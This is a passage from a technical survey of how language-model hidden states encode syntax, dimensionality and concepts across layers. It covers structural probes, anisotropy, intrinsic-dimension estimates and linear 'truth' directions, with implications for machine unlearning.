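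The scores peak between depths 0.58 and 0.67. Hewitt and Manning also limited how many dimensions B could keep, and found that UUAS stopped improving beyond 64 or 128 dimensions, although the hidden states have 768 or 1,024. The syntax this probe recovers therefore takes up a small part of the space, so an unlearning method that changed hidden states only in other directions could in principle leave it unchanged.

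### Why the distance is squared

Hewitt and Manning found that squared distances worked considerably better than unsquared ones, but did not establish why. Coenen, Reif and colleagues offered a geometric explanation in *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT* (2019).

Plain distances can match the syntax tree of "the dog barked" if the three words are points on a line. They fail once a word has three dependents. In "She gave him books", the words "she", "him" and "books" all depend on "gave", so each should be at distance 1 from "gave" and 2 from the other two. For "she" and "him" to be 2 apart, "gave" has to lie exactly halfway between them on a straight line. The same is true for "she" and "books". But then "him" and "books" are at the same point, and their distance is 0 instead of 2.

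Squared distances can match the path lengths in a tree if every link has its own direction, at right angles to all the others. For example, if "gave" is at (0, 0, 0) and its dependents are at (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), each dependent is at squared distance 1 from "gave", and any two dependents are at squared distance 1² + 1² = 2. The same construction works for any tree, with the root at zero and every other word one unit step from its head in a new perpendicular direction. A path of m links then consists of m perpendicular unit steps, so by Pythagoras's theorem the squared distance between its ends is m. A tree of n words needs n − 1 dimensions, so 64 are enough for any single sentence of up to 65 words, although the probe has to use the same 64 for every sentence.

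Coenen and colleagues also state that for any power below 2, some trees have no exact fit. For powers above 2, every tree has one, but the researchers know of no simple way to describe it. A model could also approximate their layout without accounting for the rest of the tree. Random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular, so the model could place each word by adding a random unit step to its head's vector. This makes it plausible that training would lead to such a layout, but it isn't evidence that BERT computes one this way.

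In practice BERT's trees are distorted. At layer 16 of the larger model, the average squared length of a link ranges from about 1.2 to 2.5 depending on the grammatical relation, where the ideal is 1. Coenen and colleagues suspect that these differences carry information beyond what a dependency tree contains.

### Which relation, and in which direction

A squared distance can show that "dog" and "barked" are linked, but not that "dog" is the subject or which word depends on the other. Swapping i and j leaves |B(h_i − h_j)|² unchanged but reverses the vector B(h_i − h_j), so the vector could carry the missing information. The survey *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) credits Chi and colleagues (2020) with the idea that links of the same type, such as those between an adjective and its noun, might point in a similar direction.

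*A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (Diego-Simón, D'Ascoli and colleagues, 2024) introduces a probe based on this principle. Polar coordinates describe a point by a distance and an angle. The polar probe uses the length of the difference between two word vectors to predict whether the words are linked, and the orientation of that difference to predict the type and direction of the link. It therefore predicts a labelled, directed tree, and a linear map can still read the code it looks for.

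The two accounts can't both be exactly true. In "big old dog", both adjectives depend on "dog" through the same type of link. If all links of that type had the same direction and length, "big" and "old" would be at the same point, but the squared distance between them should be 2 to match the tree. Links of the same type can therefore share only part of their direction, and the more they share, the worse the distances fit. Since the measured distances match the tree only approximately, both patterns can hold approximately.

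Relation types can also be decoded from attention weights, without hidden states. Coenen and colleagues gave a linear classifier the attention weights between two linked words from every attention head in the 12-layer BERT, and it chose the right relation out of 30 in 71.9% of cases. Because the classifier used all layers together, this result doesn't show which layers hold the information.

### How much of the tree is readable early

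*Do Transformers Parse while Predicting the Masked Word?* (Zhao, Panigrahi and colleagues, 2023) gives reasons to doubt that the middle-layer peak means BERT works out the tree about halfway up. Earlier work had found that structural probes did much worse on grammatical nonsense sentences. To rule out that probes rely on meaning, the researchers trained small BERT-like models on ten million artificial sentences, generated from a grammar with the statistics of English but no meaning. Their probes recovered a different kind of tree, which divides the sentence into nested phrases. They scored the probes with F1, which combines the share of true phrases a probe finds with the share of its predictions that are right.

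The word vectors at layer 0 gave an F1 of at most about 40%, about the same as assuming that every phrase branches to the right. At layer 1, a linear probe reached at least 60% in all models but one, which had only three attention heads per layer. The score levelled off at layer 3 or 4. A one-layer model scored 63% on real English sentences, compared with 69% for the best layer of the 12-layer model.

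In a simpler test, the researchers gave a small neural network the vectors of three adjacent words from layer 0, before any transformer layer, where they contain only the words' identities and positions. The network reached an F1 of 64% on real sentences, compared with 39% when given one word's vector and the end-of-sentence marker. A word and its two neighbours are therefore enough for much of what counts as recovering the tree.

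One reason is that most phrases are short. In a perfectly balanced tree, half the phrases have two words, so a probe can get a decent F1 score while failing on long ones. Zhao and colleagues also had probes predict how likely each stretch of words was to form a phrase. For two-word stretches, a linear probe on the last layer of the 12-layer model reached a correlation of 0.88, compared with 0.62 on a control task with random targets. For ten-word stretches, it reached 0.51, below the control's 0.58.

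Word identity can't explain why accuracy jumped from 61% at layer 0 to 76% at layer 1, because layer 0 already contains it. Probes at layer 1 could still benefit from word identity, as with part of speech, and selectivity does rise more slowly than accuracy, from 8 points at layer 1 to 18 at layer 4 and 21 at layer 9. But between layers 4 and 9, selectivity rose only because words became harder to identify, which lowered accuracy on the control task. The tree became no easier to read over those layers, since accuracy on the real task stayed at 80%.

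These were small models trained on artificial text, and they never had to predict a word from its meaning, so the exact layers may not carry over to BERT. Still, a peak in the middle layers needs a different reading. It shows where the total is highest, which may be where the last links, mostly longer ones, become readable, several layers after many of the short ones. Someya, Yoshida and colleagues (2025) found support for this reading in BERT itself. In *Derivational Probing*, they combined the structural probe with the expected-layer measure and concluded that BERT builds its trees from the bottom up, with small units before larger ones.

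### Decoders and distant words

A decoder can represent such trees even though its hidden state at "dog" is fixed before the model has processed "barked". The probe only needs the later word's vector to be at the right distance from the earlier word's, and the model has access to "dog" when it computes the vector for "barked".

Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, trained 64-dimensional structural probes throughout three encoders and two decoders. In BERT, ModernBERT and GPT-2, which apply attention and the MLP in sequence, they measured the residual stream both after attention and after the MLP.

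| Model | Type | Layers | Best UUAS (%) | Layer of the peak | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | encoder | 12 | 81.5 | 8 (after attention) | 0.67 |
| DeBERTa-v3-base | encoder | 12 | 78.8 | 9 | 0.75 |
| ModernBERT-base | encoder | 22 | 76.2 | 15 (after attention) | 0.68 |
| GPT-2 | decoder | 12 | 77.6 | 8 (after attention) | 0.67 |
| GPT-J-6B | decoder | 28 | 78.3 | 8 | 0.29 |

The decoders do nearly as well as BERT and better than ModernBERT. The position of the peak varies more between models. Four of the models peak at about two thirds of their depth or slightly above, but GPT-J, by far the largest of the five, peaks more than ten layers away from that point. Because there is only one probe per measurement point, it is unclear how far the peaks would move in another training run.

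As a control, the researchers probed a version of RoBERTa trained on sentences with their words in random order. The probe's UUAS never exceeded 9.3%. This is about chance, since a random tree over n words contains any given link with probability 2/n, or 8% for a 25-word sentence. Evidently the probe can't construct trees just from which words tend to occur together.

The study also scored each of 42 grammatical relations separately. Links inside fixed phrases such as "as well as" were among the easiest to recover, and links between a main clause and an adverbial clause ("burned because I forgot") were among the hardest. In all five models, accuracy fell steeply as the distance between linked words grew to a few words, then levelled off. Deeper layers were better at recovering long links. Relations were also harder to recover if their heads varied a lot in meaning. This variety, the average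 distance between linked words and the spread of that distance together accounted for 74% of the differences between relations in BERT. Vigneaux and colleagues conclude that the models' representation of a relation depends partly on the particular words involved, so it is less abstract than a rule of grammar.

The published evidence for decoders newer than GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-J (2021) is thinner but points the same way. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) reports that all 13 of its probes improved from the token vectors to a plateau in the middle of the network and then declined moderately. Their best UUAS was between 56% and 67%, but on a different collection of sentences, so the lower scores don't show that newer models represent syntax less well. *Gated Tree Cross-Attention for Checkpoint-Compatible Syntax Injection in Decoder-Only LLMs* (2026)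 describes a method for adding parse trees to Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, which raised UUAS mainly in the lower and upper layers, perhaps because the middle layers already contained most of the information the probe can detect. No one has yet proven that any of these models uses the distances to predict words, as Vigneaux and colleagues acknowledge.

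## How many dimensions hidden states occupy at each layer

Hewitt and Manning found that syntax trees take up only a small part of BERT's dimensions. Hidden states as a whole may also use far fewer dimensions than the model has, and the number may change from layer to layer. Some researchers infer what a layer does from these changes.

### A narrow cone

Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, studied the directions of hidden states in ELMo and the 12-layer versions of BERT and GPT-2. The inputs were sentences that share words, such as one about running and one about bacon that both contain "dog". A word's self-similarity at a layer is the average cosine similarity between its hidden states in different sentences. It equals 1 if the context has no effect.

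Self-similarity can mislead if all hidden states point roughly the same way, so Ethayarajh subtracted a baseline, the anisotropy of the layer:

anisotropy at layer l = average of cos(h_l(x), h_l(y)) over random word occurrences x and y

The average cosine similarity between hidden states is 0 if they spread evenly over all directions. In GPT-2 it was about 0.6 from layer 2 to layer 8, an angle of about 53 degrees, and rose to almost 1 at layer 12, so the hidden states of all words lie in a narrow cone. The average generally rose with depth in BERT and ELMo too, although it was much higher at BERT's layer 11 than at its layer 12.

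After the adjustment, self-similarity fell with depth in all three models, so hidden states became more specific to their context. Words such as "the" and "of" had some of the lowest values. They have few senses, so the variation in their hidden states must come from the variety of sentences they appear in. In GPT-2's last layer, the baseline alone would have produced an adjusted score near zero. Cosine similarity cannot exceed 1, so if the baseline is 0.99, the adjusted score cannot exceed 0.01 even for a word whose hidden state never changes. The score is therefore weak evidence for Ethayarajh's interpretation that hidden states in that layer are almost maximally context-specific.

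Hidden states form a cone if they all contain the same large vector. Suppose this shared vector has length 3, and each state adds its own vector of length 1, perpendicular to the shared vector and to the vectors the other states add. The cosine similarity of any two states is then 9 / (9 + 1) = 0.9. Subtracting the shared vector reduces the similarity to 0. Biś and colleagues (2021) found that subtracting the average hidden state made real models almost isotropic.

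Researchers disagree about where the shared vector comes from. Gao and colleagues (2019) traced it to the training objective, which keeps pushing the vectors of rare and unused tokens in one direction. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot, 2024) tested this on models that take characters or bytes as input. All of them had at least one strongly anisotropic layer, although they should be much less anisotropic if rare tokens were the only cause. Speech models had an average similarity of at least 0.2 in every layer.

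Godey and colleagues instead suspect that attention causes the anisotropy. Attention weights are computed from dot products between query and key vectors, so attention can concentrate on a few positions only if some of those dot products are large. When they added a shared vector to the inputs of an untrained transformer block, attention became more concentrated. As attention sharpened during the training of a BERT model, the average query and the average key came to point in similar or opposite directions. Calling anisotropy "inherent" is still too strong, since two vision transformers they tested had little or none. MiT was isotropic, and ViT had low anisotropy in every layer.

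A single anisotropy score also doesn't show which directions cause the anisotropy. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) makes this point about a newer measure, IsoScore*. The measure depends only on how much the hidden states vary along their main directions, so two layers with the same amounts of variation along completely different directions get the same score.

### Counting dimensions with nearest neighbours

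Hidden states that lie in a narrow cone can still occupy many dimensions. Adding the same vector to every hidden state can bring anisotropy close to 1, but it doesn't change the distances between states, and intrinsic dimension depends only on those distances.

The two-nearest-neighbour estimator, TwoNN, needs two distances for each point, r1 to its nearest neighbour and r2 to its second nearest. Assume that around each point the cloud has d dimensions and roughly constant density. The volume within a radius r then grows as r^d. The nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball of radius r2, so the probability that r2/r1 exceeds some number x is the share of the ball's volume within r2/x of the centre:

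P(r2/r1 > x) = x^(−d)

It follows that ln(r2/r1) has an average of 1/d, and for N points the estimate is

d = N / Σ ln(r2/r1)

If the mean log ratio is 0.05, the second neighbour is typically about 5% further away than the first, and d = 1 / 0.05 = 20. On a flat surface, where d = 2, the mean log ratio would be 0.5. In high dimensions, a point's nearest neighbours are almost equally far from it because nearly all of a ball's volume lies close to its surface.

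The estimated dimension depends on the scale at which it is measured. A crumpled sheet of paper looks two-dimensional only at intermediate scales. Under a microscope, its fibres extend in three dimensions, and from across the room it looks like a three-dimensional ball. Likewise, noise can distort the estimate at very small distances and curvature at large ones. GRIDE, an extension of TwoNN, therefore compares the distances to the k-th and 2k-th neighbours, and researchers look for a range of k over which the estimate is stable. In a larger sample the neighbours are closer, so the same k corresponds to a smaller scale. The shape of the curve across layers is therefore more trustworthy than the absolute numbers, and comparing numbers between studies is risky.

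### Expansion and compression in protein and image models

*The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models* (Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues, 2023) applies TwoNN to the ESM-2 family of transformers, which learn to fill in missing amino acids in protein sequences, and the iGPT family, which predict images piece by piece. At each layer, the paper averages the hidden states of a whole protein or image into one point.

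In three sizes of ESM-2, the dimension peaked in the first third of the network at about 20, 25 and 32, and the largest model had the highest peak. It then fell to between 5 and 7, stayed there for more than half of the layers, and rose again at the end. In iGPT the peaks were similar, at 25, 28 and 32, but the dimension fell only to about 22, about 40% of the way through the network. The two larger iGPT models then had a second, less pronounced peak.

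The neighbours of each point changed fastest during the first peak. In ESM-2, about half of a protein's nearest neighbours stayed the same from one layer to the next during this peak, compared with more than 90% in the larger models after the dimension had fallen. Valeriani and colleagues found that abstract properties, such as what an image shows or whether two proteins are distantly related, were clearest after the dimension fell. They therefore proposed using the dimension's minimum after the peak to choose a layer when no labels are available.

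### A peak in five language models

In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) made the same kind of measurement in OPT, Llama 3, Pythia, OLMo and Mistral. All five are decoders with 32 layers, 4,096-dimensional hidden states and 7 to 8 billion parameters. The researchers took 50,000 passages of 20 tokens from each of three corpora, Bookcorpus (novels), WikiText (Wikipedia) and the Pile (a broad mixture of sources), and divided each corpus's passages into five sets. They used the hidden state of the last token, the only one with access to the whole passage.

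The dimension peaked in all five models and never rose above the tens. In four of them, the peak began at about layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20. In OPT, it lasted from about layer 17 to layer 23. There was usually a second peak near the end, which was smaller than the main one except in OLMo, where it was as high. A smaller and a larger version of Pythia showed the same pattern, and the peak was higher in larger models.

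Two controls support the idea that the peak reflects something the models have learned about language. Untrained models had no peak, and in Pythia it grew during training. When the researchers shuffled the tokens of each corpus, which preserves word frequencies but destroys grammar, meaning and predictability, the dimension stayed low at all layers. The neighbourhood scale k sometimes differed between normal and shuffled text (for Llama on Bookcorpus, it was 32 for normal text and 128 for shuffled text). But for OPT and Pythia the scales on that corpus were identical, and normal text still had the higher peak. Because shuffling removes grammar, meaning and predictability together, this control can't show which of them the peak depends on.

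To compare layers and models, Cheng and colleagues used a measure called information imbalance. It starts from each passage's nearest neighbour in space A and looks up how near that neighbour is in space B:

Δ(A → B) = (2/N) × average rank in B of the nearest neighbour in A

With 10,000 passages, an average rank of 50 gives a Δ of 0.01, which means A predicts the neighbourhoods in B very well. If the neighbourhoods in A and B are unrelated, the average rank is about 5,000 and Δ is about 1. Between different models, values below 0.1 were concentrated where the two peaks overlapped, although some occurred elsewhere. Within a model, the peak layers predicted the neighbourhoods of the first layer poorly. Passages that are close together at the peak are therefore often far apart in the first layer, which fits the idea that they share something more abstract than their wording.

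The researchers also trained probes on some of the tasks that Jawahar and colleagues had used for BERT. Probes for sentence length and for which words occur became less accurate from around the start of the peak. Accuracy at detecting swapped words, swapped clauses and randomly replaced words reached or neared its maximum within the peak, as did accuracy at classifying film reviews as positive or negative and comments as toxic or harmless. OPT is the most informative case because its peak came later and its probe accuracy also levelled off later. Without OPT, the match could simply mean that both happen somewhere in the first half of a network.

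After the peak, accuracy on these abstract tasks mostly stayed high while the dimension fell, so the information can be decoded without a high dimension. For unlearning, the start of the peak could at best suggest the earliest layers where abstract information is available. It gives no reason to target the peak layers rather than later ones. The curve also can't be used to locate a particular fact, because it averages over thousands of unrelated passages.

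Valeriani and colleagues found abstract information most clearly after the peak rather than within it. Cheng and colleagues attribute some of this difference to method. The earlier study averaged over all tokens and tested whether each point's nearest neighbours belonged to the same class. That test works only if class largely determines the distances between points, whereas a trained probe can succeed even if class varies along only one of forty directions. Both results would follow if the information became available during the expansion and stood out more once other variation had disappeared.

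Cheng and colleagues also compared the peak with how well the models predict text. They measured this by surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability a model gives to the actual next token, so lower is better. Across the 15 combinations of model and corpus, surprisal tended to be lower when the peak came earlier (rank correlation 0.65, p = 0.01) and, less clearly, when it was higher (−0.46, p = 0.09). The 15 points are far from independent, because they come from only five models and each model's peak begins at nearly the same layer whatever the corpus. OPT is the only model with a much later peak and may account for much of the correlation. An early peak could leave more layers for refining the prediction, as the researchers suggest, but data from five models can't rule out that OPT predicts text less well for unrelated reasons.

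### Entropy, and which layers make the best embeddings

An embedding is a single vector that represents a whole text, for example to find or group similar documents. People often take it from a model's last layer. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin et al., 2025) tested every layer of Pythia, Llama 3, BERT and Mamba, which isn't a transformer, on 32 classification, clustering and reranking tasks. On nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last one, and the best layer was often around the middle. The average gain ranged from 2 to 16 percentage points. Choosing the best layer after seeing the scores inflates the gain, but that could hardly explain 16 points.

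To explain the gain, the researchers measured how widely the hidden states spread at each layer. They calculated how the total squared length of the states divides among perpendicular directions. If p_i is the share along direction i, the entropy is

S = −Σ p_i ln p_i

If four directions have equal shares, S = ln 4 ≈ 1.39. If one direction has 97% and the other three have 1% each, S is about 0.17. When applied to all tokens in one prompt, this measure dipped strongly in the middle layers of Pythia, especially in larger versions. It stayed high throughout BERT and changed less with depth in Mamba.

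Skean and colleagues also measured invariance. They made two slightly altered copies of each prompt, for instance by swapping characters, and tested whether the copies' hidden states were closer to each other than to those of other prompts. Another measure, curvature, is the average angle by which the path through successive tokens' hidden states turns at each token. In the 410-million-parameter version of Pythia, all these measures correlated strongly with performance on the embedding tasks. However, the correlations are across the 24 layers of a single model. Performance peaks near the middle layers, so almost any quantity with its highest or lowest value there would correlate with it.

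The researchers interpret the dip as the model discarding noise, and suggest that next-token prediction causes it. Their comparison with vision models supports the second claim. An image model trained to predict the next patch had a dip and did best at intermediate layers, while four vision transformers with other training objectives improved all the way to the last layer. However, BERT is a counterexample to the link between the dip and performance, because it has no marked dip but its intermediate layers also make better embeddings than its last. A simpler explanation for why intermediate layers do better in both kinds of language model, which Skean and colleagues also mention, is that the last layer has to help predict particular tokens.

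### Why one study finds a peak and another a dip

A dip in the middle layers seems to contradict the peak that Cheng and colleagues found. One possible reason is that they compared the last tokens of many texts, while Skean and colleagues compared all the tokens in one text. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models* (Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues, 2025) helps to test this by estimating the intrinsic dimension of the tokens within single prompts, using 2,244 prompts of 1,024 tokens and four of the models in Cheng and colleagues' study. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) instead samples hidden states at successive steps while a model writes solutions to school mathematics problems.

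| Study | Points in the cloud | Measure | Shape across the layers | Effect of shuffled or random tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valeriani and colleagues | one average per protein or image | intrinsic dimension | early peak, then a fall | – |
| Cheng and colleagues | last tokens of many texts | intrinsic dimension | peak, early or in the middle | lower |
| Viswanathan and colleagues | all tokens of one prompt | intrinsic dimension | peak, early to middle | higher |
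| Skean and colleagues | all tokens of one prompt | entropy | dip in the middle (Pythia) | higher, mainly in the first layers |
| Zhang and colleagues | steps of written solutions | intrinsic dimension | dip in the middle | – |

Shuffling has opposite effects because the points are chosen differently. Tokens in a coherent text have related meanings, which limits how their hidden states vary, and shuffling removes this limit. Last tokens from thousands of unrelated passages have little in common. Their hidden states may vary because the model combines each passage into something specific, which it can't do with shuffled words.

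But the choice of points cannot explain the dip in entropy, because the intrinsic dimension of tokens within a prompt also peaks in the early to middle layers. The explanation must be a difference between the measures or between the models, since the two studies used different sizes of Pythia. Entropy depends on how the total squared length divides among directions, while intrinsic dimension depends on how many ways a state can differ from its near neighbours. A cloud shaped like a long, thick cable has low entropy because most of its extent is along one direction, but a high intrinsic dimension if it is thick in many others. Skean and colleagues' formula also doesn't subtract the average hidden state, so it counts any vector that all the states share. In the earlier example, a shared vector of length 3 accounts for 90% of the squared length. The dip could therefore partly reflect greater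 anisotropy in the middle layers, even if the states vary in as many ways as before.

The relation between dimension and surprisal depends on whether one compares prompts or models. Viswanathan and colleagues found that, within one model, prompts with a higher dimension had higher surprisal. Cheng and colleagues found a weak tendency for models whose dimension peaks higher to have lower surprisal. Both findings can hold because a difficult prompt may have more varied hidden states, and so may a better model.

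The dimension of a prompt's hidden states carries information about its content. A linear classifier given only this dimension at each of Llama's layers distinguished malicious from benign prompts with 90% to 94% accuracy on three datasets. In one dataset, the benign texts came from the Pile, so the classifier could have detected the type of text rather than malicious content. On another, accuracy fell from 92% to 60% when the prompts were 100 to 200 tokens long. Viswanathan and colleagues consider their estimates reliable only for prompts of about 500 tokens or more.

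### Interventions on layers and on dimension

Most links between geometry and function, including those with surprisal and embedding quality, are correlations. The shuffled-text and untrained-model controls show that the peak depends on learned processing of ordered language, but not that the model's performance depends on the peak.

Zhang and colleagues scored attention heads by whether they mainly combine or preserve information, and then removed heads from Gemma 3, an open model from Google with 12 billion parameters. Removing the combining heads, which were most common in the middle layers of their main model, reduced accuracy more than removing random heads. Removing the preserving heads reduced it least. Later layers also depended more on the middle layers' contributions than on those of the outer layers. The dimension of the hidden states fell at similar depths, but the researchers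 didn't manipulate it. Their results are evidence that these heads and layers matter for reasoning, but would be just as compatible with a rise in dimension at those depths.

A direct test of whether the peak in dimension matters in itself would restrict the hidden states at one layer to fewer directions while the model runs, leave the other layers alone, and repeat this at different depths. If the peak matters, the restriction should do more damage there than elsewhere. Cheng and colleagues list constraining the dimension of different layers among the experiments still needed to establish a causal connection.

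## Concepts as directions, and how the directions change with depth

Intrinsic dimension counts directions but does not measure what they mean. According to the linear representation hypothesis, many directions correspond to concepts, so shifting a hidden state along one of them can make the text more French or more positive, for example. If so, deleting one direction might be enough to remove a concept from a layer, but this requires knowing the concept's direction at that layer, which may differ from its direction a few layers below.

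### What the hypothesis claims

Kiho Park, Yo Joong Choe and Victor Veitch gave the hypothesis a precise form in 2023, for the last step of a language model. As *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) restates it, the model gives token y a probability proportional to

exp(λ(x) · γ(y))

where λ(x) is the final hidden state for the text x, and γ(y) is the vector for y in the output matrix. A concept with two values, such as male and female, has a direction w if every pair of tokens that differ only in this concept satisfies an equation like

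γ("queen") − γ("king") = α w

with α positive. The step from "actor" to "actress" may be longer than the step from "king" to "queen", but it has to point the same way.

In the second version, a direction in the hidden state represents the concept if adding it changes the odds of "queen" against "king" but does not affect independent concepts, such as whether the next word is English or French. The first version is closer to measuring a concept with a probe, and the second is closer to changing it, which researchers call steering. *Beyond the Black Box*, a 2026 survey, credits Park and colleagues with connecting the two through what they call the causal inner product.

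The connection is possible because a model's outputs don't determine the angles between its vectors. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the freedom this leaves. For any invertible matrix A and fixed vector γ_0, one can replace each output vector γ(y) by A(γ(y) − γ_0) and the final state λ by A^(−T)λ, where A^(−T) is the inverse of A's transpose. The dot product then becomes

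λ · γ(y) − λ · γ_0

The second term is the same for every token, so the probabilities don't change, but the angles between vectors can. Park and colleagues choose A so that concepts that can vary independently have directions at right angles. The same vector can then be used to measure a concept and to change it.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that there is a family of linear representation hypotheses. For research on layers, the most important distinction is between a concept having a linear boundary and having a consistent direction. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) points out that linear separability doesn't guarantee a consistent direction. A linear probe succeeds if a flat boundary separates two classes, even if changing the concept moves each hidden state in a somewhat different direction.

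### Finding a direction

Researchers usually find a concept's direction either by training a probe with logistic regression, which fits a flat boundary between two classes, or by subtracting the average hidden state of one class from that of the other. The two methods can give different directions, as Marks and Tegmark (2023) explain in *The Geometry of Truth*.

Suppose each hidden state has only two numbers. A true statement adds (1, 0) and a false one adds (−1, 0). An unrelated feature, such as the topic, adds either (2, 2) or (−2, −2). True statements are then at (3, 2) and (−1, −2), and false ones are at (1, 2) and (−3, −2).

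The true statements average (1, 0) and the false ones average (−1, 0), so the difference of means is (2, 0), which points exactly in the direction of truth. It makes a poor classifier here, because the first number is negative for one of the true statements and positive for one of the false ones. Logistic regression finds the direction (1, −1). The first number minus the second is 1 for both true statements and −1 for both false ones, so this probe classifies all four correctly, but its direction is 45 degrees away from truth.

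The difference matters when changing hidden states. Adding (2, 0) to the false statement at (1, 2) gives (3, 2), which is the position of a true statement. The matching shift for the logistic probe, (1, −1), gives (2, 1), which makes the statement true but also halves the topic's contribution. Deleting the direction (2, 0) leaves both true and false statements at (0, 2) and (0, −2). Deleting (1, −1) leaves the true statements at (2.5, 2.5) and (−1.5, −1.5) and the false ones at (1.5, 1.5) and (−2.5, −2.5), so their averages still differ.

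Marks and Tegmark cite a theorem by Belrose and colleagues that if two classes have the same mean, no linear predictor can do better than a constant guess. Deleting a single direction therefore makes a two-valued concept linearly undecodable only if that direction is the difference between the class means. The theorem applies to the layer where the deletion takes place, so later layers might still rebuild the concept from non-linear traces, as BERT's did with part of speech.

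### True and false statements

Marks and Tegmark looked for a truth direction in Meta's Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They used statements built from simple templates about the countries cities are in, the meanings of Spanish words and the sizes of numbers. They also used negated statements, statements joined with "and" or "or", and less tidy collections from earlier work.

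A probe might detect whether a statement is probable rather than whether it is true. Negated statements help separate the two. In the 70B model, truth and probability have a correlation of 0.85 for the statements about cities but −0.63 for their negations, since "France" is still the most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in". The researchers also collected text that was likely or unlikely but contained no facts.

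To find the relevant hidden states, Marks and Tegmark gave the 13B model a prompt asking whether "The city of Chicago is in Canada" is true, and patched in hidden states from a run with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago". Three groups of states affected the answer. One was at the city's name, one at the end of the statement and its full stop, and one at the position where the model answers. They inferred that the second group represents whether the statement is true, and used that group's highest layer, layer 15 of 40, for most of their analysis of this model.

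At that layer, plotting the states along their two directions of greatest variation visibly separates true statements from false ones. This separation appears quickly in the early-middle layers, though it appears later for statements joined by "and". The direction from false to true also changes with depth. In the lower layers of the 13B model, the direction for statements about cities is opposite to the direction for their negations. The two are roughly at right angles around layer 12 and align in later layers.

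Marks and Tegmark suggest that the lower layers mainly represent how closely a city and a country are associated, and that truth becomes prominent later. Let t be the strength of truth and a the strength of association. For ordinary statements, the step from false to true is along (t, a). For negated ones it is along (t, −a), since "Paris is not in Japan" is true but pairs unassociated places. The cosine similarity of the two steps is

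(t² − a²) / (t² + a²)

This is −1 if the layer represents only association, 0 if both are equally strong, and 0.8 if truth is three times as strong. The explanation fits the plots, although no experiment isolated association. It implies that a "truth direction" learned from ordinary statements at a low layer could mostly represent something other than truth. Averaging over both kinds of statement cancels the association and leaves (t, 0).

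Transfer between datasets gives some evidence that the models represent a general notion of truth. In the two larger models, probes trained only on statements that one number is larger or smaller than another were over 95% accurate on Spanish translations. Probes trained to distinguish likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on some datasets where truth and probability conflict.

To test whether the model uses a probe's direction, the researchers shifted the middle group of hidden states along it and measured how much this changed the model's judgments of Spanish translations. A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means the model judged false statements to be true as confidently as actual true ones, or the reverse.

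| Training data | Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | difference of means | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and negations | logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and negations | difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
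| "Larger than" | difference of means | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | difference of means | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Likely and unlikely text | difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

A direction learned from cities can thus change judgements about Spanish vocabulary. The two methods classify the translations about equally well, but the difference of means has a far larger effect in the 13B model. Adding "smaller than" statements to the training data made the probes more accurate but weakened the intervention in that model, and Marks and Tegmark could not explain why. A probe's accuracy is a poor guide to whether the model uses the probe's direction.

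The last row is a reason for caution. Truth and probability correlate at 0.95 for the translations, so some of the effect could come from shifting how plausible a statement seems. Negated translations would have been a harder test. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that they can't distinguish truth from related properties such as being commonly believed. Because they shifted the whole group of states together, the scores don't show which layer in the group matters most.

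### Animals and dogs

In later work, Park, Choe, Jiang and Veitch extended the hypothesis to concepts like "animal" that, unlike "male", have no natural opposite. According to the summary in *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025), each concept has a vector with a fixed length as well as a direction, and a category with several members typically corresponds to a simplex. A simplex is the simplest shape with a given number of corners, such as a triangle for three members or a tetrahedron for four.

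The vector for "animal" should also be at right angles to the step from "animal" to "dog". Suppose "animal" is (2, 0, 0), "dog" is (2, 1, 0), "cat" is (2, 0, 1) and "horse" is (2, −1, −1). The step from "animal" to "dog" is then (0, 1, 0), which is perpendicular to (2, 0, 0). Adding the "animal" vector to the final hidden state raises the scores of "dog", "cat" and "horse" by 2 × 2 = 4 each. All three become more probable relative to "table", but their probabilities relative to one another stay the same, because the step from "animal" to each of them is perpendicular to the "animal" vector.

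*When Language Representations Interact* (2026) reports this pattern for languages. Three related languages form a triangle, and four form a tetrahedron. These shapes are roughly perpendicular to the direction of the languages' family, such as Germanic.

The simplex itself is weak evidence, since any three points not on a line form a triangle. The right angles can also arise without any hierarchy. If the vectors for a list of unrelated words are equally long and perpendicular to each other, as random vectors in a high-dimensional space nearly are, then the difference between any one of them and their average is perpendicular to the average. A category vector close to the average of its members would therefore produce right angles for random lists too, so the comparison with such lists is essential.

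This geometry describes the output vectors and the final hidden state, which the model multiplies together. By itself it does not describe the earlier layers, where unlearning methods often intervene. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) notes that ordinary classification networks also arrange their categories as a simplex at the last layer. The shape may therefore come from the task of choosing among outputs. The residual stream tends to keep the same coordinates from layer to layer, so similar angles could appear in earlier layers, but confirming this would require measuring them there.

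### Days of the week

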